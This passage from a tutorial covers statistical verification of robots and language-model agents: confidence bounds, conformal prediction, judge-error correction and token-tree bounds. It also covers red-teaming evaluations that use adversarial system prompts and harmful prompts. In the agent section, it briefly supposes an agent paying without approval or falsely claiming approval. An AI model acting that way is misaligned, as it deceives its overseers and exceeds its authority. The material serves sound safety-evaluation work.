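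Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving policy in the simulator MetaDrive on seven combined routes and four rules, which gave 28 cases. They compared 1,000 direct simulations of each route with estimates built from 1,000 runs of each piece of the route. In most cases, the two results differed by less than 0.06. The largest gap was 0.116 (0.310 from direct simulation and 0.426 from the combined estimate). Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large, and the researchers attribute it to cars entering later pieces in different states from those in the separate simulations.

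Given 15 minutes for each route, the combined method generated 14.6 times as many runs as direct simulation on average, because the pieces are shorter and can run in parallel. Its estimates deviated from its own earlier ones by 0.029 on average, compared with 0.039 for direct simulation. Because each method was compared only with itself, a constant bias in the combined method would not show. When both methods had the same total computing time for each route, the deviations were 0.038 for the combined method and 0.039 for direct simulation. The saving comes from running the pieces in parallel and using the same runs for many routes.

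Some of the direct results are hard to reconcile. On a straight road followed by an intersection, 32.5% of drives broke a rule against driving slowly for too long. When the same straight road led to the intersection only a third of the time, at least about 10.8% of drives should have broken the rule, but only 2% did. The two sets of simulations probably used different conditions.

The combined estimate also has no simple guarantee, because the smoothing becomes exact only as the number of runs grows. The Clopper-Pearson formula therefore does not apply to the weighted result. The method is useful for finding risky routes early, so a designer can then simulate the important ones directly.

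### Bounds on what a camera gets wrong

Another approach uses samples only for the part of the loop that nobody can model well, and proofs for the rest. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) consider systems in which a network estimates position from a camera image or laser scan. The equations of motion and the controller are known, but the error in the position estimate is not.

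Conformal prediction uses the errors in past runs to bound the error in the next one. Suppose a robot's designers record the largest position error in each of 999 runs, and the 990th smallest of these is four centimetres. If the next run comes from the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among all 1,000 runs, so the probability that it is at most four centimetres is at least 0.99.

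The general rule is to take the error with rank

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

out of N, where α is the permitted probability of exceeding the limit and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The runs must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy this, but successive moments within one run do not.

Reachability analysis then computes, for each step in turn, a set that contains every position the robot could have if the error never exceeds four centimetres. If none of these sets touches an obstacle, every run whose errors stay within the limit is safe, so a new run is safe with probability at least 0.99.

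Small errors add up over many steps, and the sets can become too large to prove anything. Geng and colleagues reduce this problem by using different error limits in different parts of the state space, because a camera image, for example, may be blurrier at high speed than at low speed. A search algorithm chooses the regions, and when the sets split into several branches, the program merges similar ones. They tested the method on a simulated car climbing a hill with camera input and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a laser scanner. In both cases, their sets were much smaller than those from an earlier method that varied the limit only over time.

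### How a conformal guarantee differs from an estimate of p

Statistical model checking estimates how often runs stay within a fixed limit, while conformal prediction finds the limit for a desired probability. For the robot, statistical model checking might estimate how often the position error stays below four centimetres, and conformal prediction might find the error that 99% of runs stay below.

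The probabilities also refer to different things. The conformal guarantee averages over both the recorded runs and the next run, so the limit from one particular set of recordings may cover less than 99% of future runs. If many designers each recorded 999 runs and used the 990th smallest error as the limit, about 46% of them would fall short of 99%, although usually only slightly.

Designers who want 95% confidence that their own limit covers at least 99% of future runs can take the 995th smallest error instead. Four recorded runs then exceed the limit, and four failures in 999 runs are few enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%. Statistical model checking uses the same binomial calculation. The calculation is valid even though the limit comes from the data, because the designers chose the rank (995th) in advance.

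Geng and colleagues combine the error limit with reachability analysis, which gives only a lower bound on p, the probability of a safe run. The true probability may be higher because a run that exceeds the limit may also be safe, and the computed reachable sets are larger than the true ones. If the proof fails, designers learn little about p. Direct simulation would still give them an estimate, but it needs a simulator that can generate realistic images.

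### Where the robot can end up

Samples could also be used to map everywhere the robot can reach. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is much harder than estimating p. Many sampling methods guarantee that their map misses at most a small share of the probability, such as 1%, but that share could be a thin strip that extends far from the rest of the map and into a wall.

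Liu and colleagues therefore require the map to be within a distance r of the true set everywhere. Let n be the number of state variables, R the approximate radius of the set of starting states, T the length of the run and L a limit on how quickly neighbouring paths can separate. If the number of independent samples is below

½ · (e^(LT) · R / 2r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ))

then every method has a chance of more than δ of producing an inaccurate map for at least one system of this type.

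For r = 0.1, R = 1, LT = 1 and δ = 0.05, the number of samples is about 213 with two state variables and 7.3 million with six. Doubling the length of the run raises the six-variable number to 2.9 billion. In the paper's experiments, choosing the starting states more cleverly reduced the number of samples, but the number still grew steeply with the dimension.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the number of runs needed to bound p does not depend on the system's size. If 299 runs all succeed, the designers know with 95% confidence that at most 1% of runs fail, but they don't know where any failures occur or how far the robot goes off course in them.

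### From the simulator to the machine

Suppose the robot fails in 400 of 100,000 simulated runs. The 95% interval for p is 0.9956 to 0.9964, well above the requirement. The designers then build the robot and run it 100 times in a real room, where it fails four times. The interval for the real p is 0.901 to 0.989, entirely below 0.99. Both intervals can be correct because they describe different systems. For example, the real floor may have less grip, so the robot needs a few more centimetres to stop.

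Camera and laser sensors are especially hard to simulate. Geng and colleagues point out that simple physical models leave out effects such as reflected laser rays. Learned image generators can reproduce more of these effects, but it is unclear how well they represent the real environment.

A common response is to make the simulation harsher. The stress test on Racetrack used a more slippery road, and *SMC-ES* added random errors with a standard deviation of 1% to its sensors and motors. These tests show whether a controller depends on perfect conditions, but not whether the real machine lies within the simulated range. *SMC-ES* leaves tests on physical machines to future work.

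Randomising an unknown quantity can hide a problem. Suppose the designers don't know the floor's grip, so each simulated run draws one of ten values. The robot has p = 0.999 with nine of them and p = 0.92 with the tenth. The average is 0.991, so the robot passes. But a real room has one floor, and if its grip is the tenth value, the robot will fail in 8% of runs in that room. When an unknown quantity stays constant in use, the designers should estimate p separately for each value and report the lowest result, with a correction for making ten estimates.

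Real runs provide direct evidence about the gap between simulation and reality, but counting failures is inefficient because a good robot seldom fails. Measurements such as clearance and travel time are more informative. With 100 real runs, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives 95% confidence that the measured cumulative distribution of clearances is within about 0.14 of the true one at every point. If the robot comes within five centimetres of an object in 10% of simulated runs and 30% of real ones, the designers know that the simulator is wrong, even if no real run has failed. A match is weaker evidence that the simulator is right, because differences of a few percentage points would go unnoticed and the requirement allows only 1% of runs to fail.

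The designers could also recreate each real run in the simulator, with the same starting position and floor, and check whether the two verdicts agree. If they disagree in at most a fraction η of runs, the real p is at least the simulated p minus η. With a simulated p of exactly 0.996, this bound guarantees a real p of at least 0.99 only if η is at most 0.006.

 Showing this with 95% confidence takes 498 real runs without a disagreement, whereas 299 real runs without a failure would establish the requirement directly.

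Simulation therefore does little to reduce the number of real runs needed to support a claim about the machine itself, unless the designers assume that the simulator is accurate. The betting method of Chen and Weng can reduce that number to a limited extent, because it uses simulators only to choose the bets and takes its evidence from the real runs. Simulation is more useful before physical testing, when the designers can use it to reject bad networks without real runs and to try conditions that would damage a real robot. The physical test should use the exact software that will run on the robot, since converting a network to another format or moving it to a slower processor can change its outputs or their timing.

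## Checking language models and agents

Unlike the robot's network, a language model normally samples its responses at random, so its satisfaction probability depends on both the prompts people send and the responses it samples.

### Runs of text and runs of tool calls

When a model generates text, a run is one prompt and its complete response, which ends at the model's end marker or a length cap. The system being checked includes both the weights and the temperature setting, which controls how random the sampling is.

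An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a payment service or a database. A run is one attempt at a task, including every tool call and result in order, and ends when the agent stops or reaches a step limit. The agent's memory and the databases it uses must be reset to the same state before each run, or an approval left over from one run could affect the next.

Suppose the robot's designers let an agent order spare parts, and it must not pay before a manager approves. Dantas and colleagues treat an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions, so temporal logic applies with steps in place of seconds:

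G ¬pay ∨ (¬pay U approve)

The left half of the formula covers runs in which the agent never pays. Without it, the formula would reject a run in which the manager never approves and the agent correctly pays nothing.

The formula can still miss an unapproved payment. If the manager approves a $40 wheel, and the agent pays for the wheel and then for a $4,000 camera, the formula is true because an approval came before the first payment. To catch this, the monitor has to match each payment to an earlier approval with the same order number and amount. It should also read the tools' logs, since an agent can write that it has approval when it doesn't.

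*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) gives a banking rule that requires the agent to eventually file a report whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000. In a finite run, "eventually" means before the run ends, so an agent that hits its step limit before filing a required report breaks the rule. The paper requires such rules to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. This number is a probability threshold θ, although the paper calls it a confidence, and checking a rule by sampling would need a separate confidence level.

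### One prompt or a population of prompts

Each prompt has its own violation probability, and the population rate is the average of these probabilities over the prompt distribution. If one prompt in 1,000 always produces a violation and the others never do, the population rate is 0.1%, but anyone who knows one of the bad prompts can cause a violation every time.

For a single prompt, repeated responses are independent, so the Clopper-Pearson interval applies directly. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one prompt at two temperatures and saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0. If no sampled response is harmful, the interval's lower limit is zero, so it can't show that the model ever responds harmfully.

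Confidence bounds computed separately for many prompts may not all hold at once. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) drew a million samples for each of 50 harmful prompts, which took about two weeks on eight processors. It reports a 99% bound for each prompt and states that the bounds don't hold jointly. They would hold jointly if the permitted error for each prompt were 0.01/50 instead of 0.01. For a prompt whose million samples all pass, this change would raise the upper bound on the failure rate only from 4.6 to 8.5 per million.

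### Why 20,000 responses may count as 3,000

To estimate the population rate, a team may draw m responses to each of N prompts. Marks for the same prompt are correlated, just like those for perturbed copies of one picture. Let r be the correlation between two such marks, and p the probability that a random response satisfies the property. The sum of the m marks for one prompt has m variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of r · p(1 − p). The variance of the overall success rate is therefore

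p(1 − p)/(N · m) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Dividing the number of responses by it gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative. For 1,000 prompts with 20 responses each:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 6,897 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 2,985 |
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 |

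Treating responses to the same prompt as independent runs is most misleading when there are no violations. Suppose 100 prompts with 100 responses each produce none. Treating these as 10,000 independent runs would put the violation rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence. But if 1% of prompts always cause a violation, a random sample of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of missing all of them. We also can't detect the correlation between responses to the same prompt from this sample, because every response has the same result.

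The simplest remedy, as with pictures, is to draw a new prompt for every response. Drawing several responses per prompt makes sense when prompts are expensive. If a prompt costs C, a response costs c, and responses to the same prompt have correlation r, the variance for a given budget is lowest at about m = √(C(1 − r)/(c · r)) responses per prompt. With prompts 50 times as expensive as responses and r = 0.3, m is about 11.

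Hidden common causes matter even more when an agent makes many attempts at a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that must pass several milestones to complete something dangerous. Suppose there are two milestones, and in 1% of campaigns a leaked password makes every attempt succeed, while in the rest every attempt fails. The first attempt at each milestone then has a 1% chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the probability of passing both milestones in two attempts would be 0.01%, but the actual probability is 1%.

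The conclusions testers can draw also depend on how much progress an agent loses when it fails. Suppose testers try each of four milestones ten times from a prepared starting point, and the agent always fails. If every later failure sends the agent back to the beginning, they can conclude with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they can conclude this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume, and the test cannot check, that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before.

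### When the judge makes mistakes

A monitor can read a payment log exactly, but deciding whether a response is harmful usually takes a judge, often another language model. Let t be the true violation rate, d the share of violations the judge detects and f the share of acceptable responses it wrongly flags. The observed rate is

o = d · t + f · (1 − t)

With t = 0.1%, d = 90% and f = 1%, o is 0.09% + 0.999%, or about 1.1%. The observed rate is 11 times the true one, and only about one flag in 12 is a real violation. Solving for t gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

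t = (o − f)/(d − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) pairs this correction with a confidence interval that also accounts for the uncertainty in d and f, which come from a set of responses that people have labelled. To a first approximation, the standard error of t is

√(Var(o) + (1 − t)² · Var(f) + t² · Var(d)) / (d − f)

Suppose the judge has marked 100,000 independent responses, and people have labelled 1,000 acceptable responses and 100 violations to measure f and d. The standard error is about 0.36 percentage points, nearly all of it from f, so the corrected rate is 0.1% plus or minus 0.7 percentage points. With 12 false alarms among the 1,000 acceptable responses instead of 10, the estimate would have been −0.13%.

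More labels would narrow the interval, but reducing its half-width to 0.05 percentage points would take about 192,000 labels on acceptable responses, even with unlimited judged responses. People could get the same precision without a judge by labelling about 15,400 random responses.

When violations are rare, it takes much less work to have people read everything the judge flags. In this example, they would read about 1,089 responses and confirm about 90 violations. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the rate of confirmed violations is 0.072% to 0.111%, so the true rate is at least 0.072%. An upper limit also requires the judge's detection rate. If the judge caught 90 of 100 known violations, its detection rate is at least 82%, which puts the true violation rate below 0.111%/0.82, or about 0.13%. This upper limit holds only if the known violations resemble the ones that occur in use.

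*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined transaction agents in production, where a judge recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns and reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. The paper points out that, without independent human labels, this result puts no limit on the true rate. If the judge were known to detect at least 20% of failures, zero flags in 10,000 independent responses would limit the true rate to about 0.15%.

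Two shortcuts can invalidate the correction. One is to reuse a judge's error rates for a new model, which assumes that the judge errs equally often on the old and new models, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). The other is to try several judge prompts and keep the best, because the top score partly reflects luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) handles the second problem by testing the candidate prompts on fresh data with a Bonferroni correction.

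Judge errors and correlated marks often occur together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, across 82 scientific papers. It computed an interval by repeatedly resampling whole papers, which keeps correlated pairs together, and redrew the judge's error rates each time. The false-alarm rate was estimated from 3 errors in 94 labelled pairs, which gives a 95% interval of 0.7% to 9%. An interval this wide is tolerable when similar pairs are common, but it would be useless for estimating a violation rate of 0.1%.

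### Adding up the token tree

A program that can read the model's token probabilities can treat all possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of a violation is the total probability of the violating branches. The tree is far too large to build in full, so each method builds only part of it.

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) build a tree of the text a model could generate from a prompt. At each step, they keep the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold or they have k tokens. All other tokens lead to a single end state. For five tokens after "The player won because", with a threshold of 80% and k = 15, the tree for Llama-2-7b had about 188,000 states. It took more than five hours to build and almost four hours to check.

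The results are exact for the reduced tree, but not for the model. If every step keeps 80% of the probability, five steps keep 0.8⁵, or 33%, and the other 67% could contain a violation. In a two-token test on another model, raising k from 9 to 32,000 changed the probability of male-gendered text from 0.004 to 0.005.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* also prunes the tree, but adds the discarded probability to the upper bound, so the true value lies between the two bounds. One test model generates manufacturing plans whose steps must come in a certain order. For the version trained on 10% of the data, the tree contained no plan in the wrong order. But pruning had discarded 15.5% of the probability on average, so wrong-order plans could still have up to that probability. By comparison, if 299 plans sampled for one input contained no errors, the error rate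 for that input would be at most 1% with 95% confidence.

Tree search is better for proving that rare violations exist. Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activations to steer the search towards harmful responses. Even if the steering is poor, each harmful branch the search finds adds its exact probability to the lower bound on the probability of a harmful response. Wu and Hilton, among others, estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from model internals, but without a proven error limit.

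| Method | What it needs | What it bounds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Finished responses | Both sides, with a stated confidence | Violations too rare to appear in the sample |
| Gross and colleagues | Token probabilities | The reduced tree exactly; a violation from below | Anything outside the reduced tree |
| *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* | Token probabilities | Both sides, with certainty | Violations in the pruned part, which widen the interval |
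| Nazeri and colleagues | Token probabilities and activations | A violation from below, with certainty | Harmful branches the search doesn't reach |

Response length is the main obstacle for all the trees. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a particular 100-token response has a probability of only about 0.00003, so a tree needs a huge number of responses to cover much of the total probability. An agent's tree would also need probabilities for whatever its tools return, whereas a sampler only has to run the tools.

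### A certificate for 300 prompts

A tree can determine the result for individual prompts, while sampling covers the population of prompts. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) combined the two to test five openly available models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text.

Each test used 300 prompts drawn at random from combinations of 32 or 50 base requests with 100 to 200 adversarial system prompts (standing instructions placed before the request) written for each request. For every prompt, the program repeatedly extended the most probable unfinished response and updated its bounds on the violation probability. It labeled a prompt risky if this probability was certainly above 10%, safe if it was certainly 10% or less, and open if neither was certain when the search ended. Responses had at most 16 tokens in the email test and 32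 in the others.

The next table shows the toxicity results, based on labels from a fixed classifier. The last column combines two Clopper-Pearson limits. The lower limit includes only the risky prompts, as Wadhwa and colleagues do. The upper limit also includes the open prompts, since any of them might be risky.

| Model | Risky | Safe | Open | Share of risky prompts, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
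| Qwen3-4B | 54 | 142 | 104 | 14% to 58% |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 | 74 | 133 | 26% to 80% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 | 0 | 38 | 83% to 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 | 1 | 20 | 89% to 100% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 | 1 | 18 | 90% to 100% |

The two Qwen3 models were clearly less prone to toxic text than the other three under these prompts. In the email test, at least 42% of prompts were risky for every model, and the intervals overlapped too much to rank the models. For insecure code, the lower limits ranged from 27% to 46%.

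These intervals apply only to the combinations in the pool. The 300 code prompts share 32 base requests, about nine prompts each. For generalising to all coding requests, a correlation of 0.5 within each request would give a design effect of about 5.2, so the 300 prompts would be as informative as about 58 independent ones.

Wadhwa and colleagues report that their method certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts in the toxicity test as a "sampling verifier" limited to the same number of forward passes. That verifier adds up the probabilities of the distinct responses it has drawn and does not count how often violations occur. An ordinary binomial test would do much better. The 2,500 forward passes allowed are enough to generate 78 full-length responses, and 13 violations among them would show with 95% confidence that the violation probability exceeds 10%. A prompt with a violation probability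 of 30% would produce at least 13 violations more than 99% of the time. The tree's advantage over this test is that its verdict on each prompt has no chance of error.

### One language-model agent among 320

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, used the tool MultiVeStA to check a simulation that included a language model. The simulation was a version of Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents from two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The grid had 400 cells and about 320 agents. One agent used a language model to decide which neighbours were similar, based on sentences such as "Sky is beautiful", and the others followed the usual rule.

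MultiVeStA estimated the average share of satisfied agents at each of 60 steps, with 95% intervals no wider than 0.1. Both versions needed 20 simulations. The original took about 2 seconds and the version with the language model took 8,917, because it called the language model 1,220 times at about 7.3 seconds per call. The curves looked the same and t-tests showed no significant difference, so the researchers concluded that the dynamics were the same.

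The evidence supports only the weaker claim that the language model caused no large change in the average. An interval 0.1 wide allows an error of 0.05 either way, or 16 agents, while the one modified agent contributes only 1/320, or about 0.003. That agent could have misjudged its neighbours at every step and hardly affected the curve, unless its moves disturbed many others. If the intervals were as wide as permitted, measuring the share to within half an agent would take about 20,000 simulations, or more than 100 days at the same speed.

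Checking the agent's 1,220 answers directly would be far more informative. If all of them were correct and independent, the error rate would be at most 0.25% with 95% confidence. But the answers come from only 20 simulations, and the temperature was zero, so similar neighbourhoods probably get the same answer. If the answers within each simulation were always right or wrong together, finding all of them correct would only show that the error rate is at most 14%, at the same confidence.

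## Reading and reporting a statistical claim

Suppose a team announces that its robot is "verified with 99% confidence". The announcement gives a confidence level but no threshold for p, the robot's probability of success. Seven successes in seven runs are enough to claim with 99% confidence that p is at least 0.5, because a robot with a lower p would succeed in all seven less than 1% of the time (0.5⁷ is about 0.8%). At the same confidence level, a threshold of 0.99 requires 459 runs without a failure, and a threshold of 0.999 requires 4,603. The announcement also omits what counts as a success, where the robot started, whether it was real or simulated, and how many earlier versions failed the same test.

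### What the 99% refers to

A confidence level describes the procedure, not one result, so the announcement does not mean that this robot has a 99% chance of meeting its requirement, although many readers would take it that way. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that the stated level holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that misunderstandings of confidence intervals are common in every population studied, including people with long experience.

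The chance that an accepted network meets its requirement also depends on how many of the candidates meet it. Suppose a test is applied to 1,000 candidate networks, of which 100 are adequate, and it wrongly rejects 5% of adequate networks and wrongly accepts 5% of inadequate ones. The test accepts 95 of the 100 adequate networks and 45 of the 900 inadequate ones, so 95 of the 140 accepted networks, or about 68%, meet the requirement. If half of the candidates were adequate, the share would be 95%, and if 1% were, it would be about 16%.

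A real test's error rates depend on how far each candidate is from the threshold. Suppose the requirement is p ≥ 0.99 and a network passes if it completes 299 runs without a failure. If 100 candidates have p = 0.995 and the other 900 have p = 0.989, about 22 of the good candidates and 33 of the inadequate ones pass, so only about 40% of the accepted networks meet the requirement. If the inadequate candidates had p = 0.95 instead, almost none of them would pass and nearly every accepted network would be good, although the confidence level is 95% in both cases.

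Designers who want the probability for their own robot need a prior, as in the Bayesian methods. They can also make wrong acceptances rarer. In the first example, reducing the wrong-acceptance rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of accepted networks that are good from 68% to about 95%.

### One data set, two verdicts

The retrained robot failed in 4 of 1,000 runs. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) with an indifference region from 0.985 to 0.995 and 1% error limits accepts it. The test's steps for a success and a failure give a final score of

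996 × 0.010101 − 4 × 1.0986 = 5.67

This is above the limit of 4.595.

The one-sided 99% Clopper-Pearson limit is the value of p at which four or fewer failures in 1,000 runs has exactly a 1% probability. That value is 0.9884, which is below 0.99, so the interval does not show that the robot meets the requirement.

Both results are correct, because the SPRT only has to rule out p ≤ 0.985. The probability of four or fewer failures is 0.08% if p = 0.985 but 2.9% if p = 0.99, which is too high to rule out p = 0.99 with a 1% error limit.

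| Analysis, chosen in advance | Result | Values it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| SPRT, 0.995 against 0.985, 1% errors | accepts | 0.985 and below |
| SPRT, 0.995 against 0.99, 1% errors | continues | none yet |
| Clopper-Pearson lower limit, 95% | 0.9909 | below 0.9909 |
| Clopper-Pearson lower limit, 99% | 0.9884 | below 0.9884 |

The second SPRT has a score of 2.25 after 1,000 runs, about half of what it needs.

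Reporting that "the SPRT accepted p ≥ 0.99 with 1% error" would therefore mislead most readers. A robot with p = 0.989 misses the requirement, yet the first SPRT accepts it about 17% of the time. An accurate version is "The test accepted the robot, and would have had at most a 1% chance of doing so if p were 0.985 or less."

"Indifference level" can also mean two things. Reijsbergen and colleagues distinguish a correctness-indifference level, the distance from the threshold within which a verdict may be wrong, from a power-indifference level, the distance within which the test may not reach a verdict. A report that gives "an indifference level of 0.005" should specify which level that is.

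### The dispute over p-values

Readers can also mistake a p-value for an error rate, and an early dispute in the field centred on this mistake. Sen and colleagues wanted to judge a system from a fixed set of traces. Their basic rule accepts if the observed success rate reaches the threshold, then reports a p-value. For the retrained robot, the rule accepts because 99.6% is above 99%, and the p-value is 2.9%, the probability of four or fewer failures if p were exactly 0.99. Their paper describes the p-value as the probability of making the decision when it is incorrect.

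In *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* (2005), Younes objected that a p-value does not limit the chance of accepting a false claim. With 1,000 runs, the rule accepts any robot that fails ten times or fewer. It accepts a robot with p just below 0.99 about 58% of the time, so its error rate can be that high whatever p-value a particular sample produces. For nested formulas, Sen and colleagues used the p-values of the inner tests as if they were error limits, which affected their results. Younes instead used inner tests with indifference regions, because their error rates are limited.

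A p-value can serve as an error limit if the user sets a cutoff before seeing the data. Someone who accepts only when the p-value is at most 1% will wrongly accept at most 1% of the time. The retrained robot would not pass, which agrees with its 99% Clopper-Pearson limit.

Younes also disputed a claim about speed. Sen and colleagues had reported that their tool, VeStA, reached p-values of around 10⁻⁸ faster than an earlier sequential tool in some cases. According to Younes, Sen told him in May 2004 that they had picked the sample sizes by hand after trial experiments. The comparison was unfair because the sequential tool had to determine how many runs it needed. Sen and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that VeStA can't guarantee a bounded error.

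Their disagreement about the exact cutoff matters less. With 5 successes in 501 runs, Sen and colleagues would reject the claim that p is at least 0.01 with a p-value of 0.614, and Younes would accept it with a p-value of 0.562. Either p-value is large enough to show that the data hardly favour one answer over the other.

Younes's warning about incomplete traces is more useful to anyone who works from logs. In his example, a system reaches a certain state within 100 time units with probability 0.63, and the requirement is at least 0.9. An analyst cuts off 100 traces at time 50, when 39 have reached the state and 61 are undecided. Dropping the undecided traces leaves 39 successes out of 39. The p-value is then 0.9³⁹, or 1.6%, so a false claim looks well supported. If the analyst keeps all 100 traces, the number of successes could be anything from 39 to 100, and the data support no conclusion.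 Robot logs that end when the battery dies raise the same problem.

When a trace passes through a given state, Sen and colleagues also treat the rest of the trace as a new run from that state. Younes points out that this is valid only if the future depends on nothing but the current state. If a robot's motors heat up and lose power on long drives, for example, the state would have to include motor temperature.

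### Testing again after retraining

Designers normally retrain a network that fails its test, then test it again. If every version is inadequate and each test wrongly accepts with probability 5%, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is the worst case, in which every version is just below the threshold. If the test is 299 runs without a failure and every version has p = 0.98, the chance is only about 2.4%, but the designers don't know p.

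The simplest correction is to decide how many tests to allow and divide the permitted error among them. With ten tests and a total error of δ = 5%, each test gets 0.5%, which raises the required number of runs without a failure from 299 to 528. If the designers don't want to set a maximum, they can give test i an error limit of 6δ/(π²i²), as with repeated looks at one sample. The first test then requires 348 runs without a failure, and the tenth requires 806.

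With the correction, the retrained robot no longer passes. Its one-sided 95% limit of 0.9909 is above the threshold, but the robot was the second version the designers tested, after one that failed in 7 of 1,000 runs. To keep the total chance of approving an inadequate version at 5%, they can allow a 2.5% chance of that error in each of the two tests. The retrained robot's limit then falls to 0.9898, which is below the threshold.

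These corrections require new runs for every test, because a retrained network may have learned the old scenarios.

A reader who knows the number of attempts can roughly correct the stated error limit by multiplying it by that number. For example, if a system passes at 99% confidence on the tenth attempt, the total error is at most 10 × 1% = 10%. The reader cannot make this correction if the report mentions only the version that passed.

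### Testing many requirements

Suppose the robot has 20 requirements, each with a threshold of 0.99, and each test wrongly accepts at most 5% of the time. Whether the designers need a correction depends on what they want to claim.

If they approve the robot only when it passes all 20 tests, they need no correction. An inadequate robot violates at least one requirement, so it can be approved only if the test of that requirement errs, which has a probability of at most 5%. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* uses the same argument when both parts of a conjunction pass, and gives the conjunction the larger of their two p-values. But a good robot has 20 chances to fail. If each test wrongly rejects it 5% of the time and the tests are independent, it fails at least one 64% of the time.

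If the designers instead publish a list of the requirements that the robot passed, they need to correct for the number of tests. A robot that violates all 20 requirements could pass at least one test with a probability of up to 64% if the tests are independent. Limiting the error probability of each test to 0.25% keeps the chance of any wrong entry on the list at 5% or less, but each test then requires 597 runs without a failure instead of 299. This is the Bonferroni correction, which doesn't require the tests to be independent, so the same 597 runs can be used for all 20 requirements.

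A system that passes separate tests of twenty requirements may still violate at least one of them in many runs. If each requirement fails in 1% of runs and no two fail in the same run, 20% of runs violate a requirement. Designers who need all the requirements to hold in the same run should combine them into one formula and test that.

### From failures per run to failures per year

If a robot makes 50 trips a day, or 18,250 a year, and has a 1% probability of failure per trip, it is expected to fail about 183 times a year. The expected number of failures is the number of trips times the failure probability per trip. This holds even if the trips are not independent, provided that on average they resemble the tested runs.

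The retrained robot fails on an estimated 0.4% of trips, or 73 trips a year. The two-sided 95% interval for its failure probability is about 0.11% to 1.02%, which corresponds to between 20 and 186 expected failures a year. The count in any one year will vary around the expected number.

If the trips are independent, a robot with a 1% chance of failing on each trip has an even chance of failing at least once in 69 trips, or less than two days. If the failures are instead concentrated on certain floors, a 1% average could mean that the robot never fails in nine homes out of ten and fails about five times a day in the tenth.

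Converting to failures per hour also requires the average length of a run. If a trip takes 12 seconds on average, a 1% failure probability per trip is three failures per hour of driving.

The designers can plan a test by doing the calculation backwards. If they accept at most one expected failure per robot per year, the failure probability per trip must be at most 1/18,250. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about three times 18,250 trips without a failure, or three years' use of one robot. If they accept only one expected failure a year across a fleet of 200 robots, the test needs about 10.9 million failure-free trips.

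### What a report must state

A reader needs the following to judge a claim or repeat the work:

1. The exact system, including the version of the network, the software around it and the simulator or machine.
2. The input distribution, preferably as the program that draws from it, with the random seeds.
3. The property as a formula, with its units and time limit, how the monitor checks it, and the error rates of any learned judge.
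4. How the runs resolved open choices, such as the movements of people.
5. The threshold. For a test with an indifference region, the report should give both edges.
6. The statistical method, the confidence level or error limits, and whether an interval is one-sided or two-sided. The name of a tool is not enough, since Budde and colleagues found that many tools use unsound methods by default.
7. The stopping rule, and whether the team fixed it before the first run.
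8. The number of runs and successes, the kinds of failure, and what happened to runs that crashed or ended early. If a requirement applies only in certain situations, the report should also say how many runs contained them.
9. All earlier tests of this system and its previous versions, and all other properties that the team tested.
10. The evidence that the tested conditions resemble those in use, or a statement that there is none.

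The counts are especially valuable because a reader can use them to compute a different interval. This works only if the team fixed the number of runs in advance, so it doesn't apply to results from an SPRT.

### A complete example

This report describes a third version of the robot's network:

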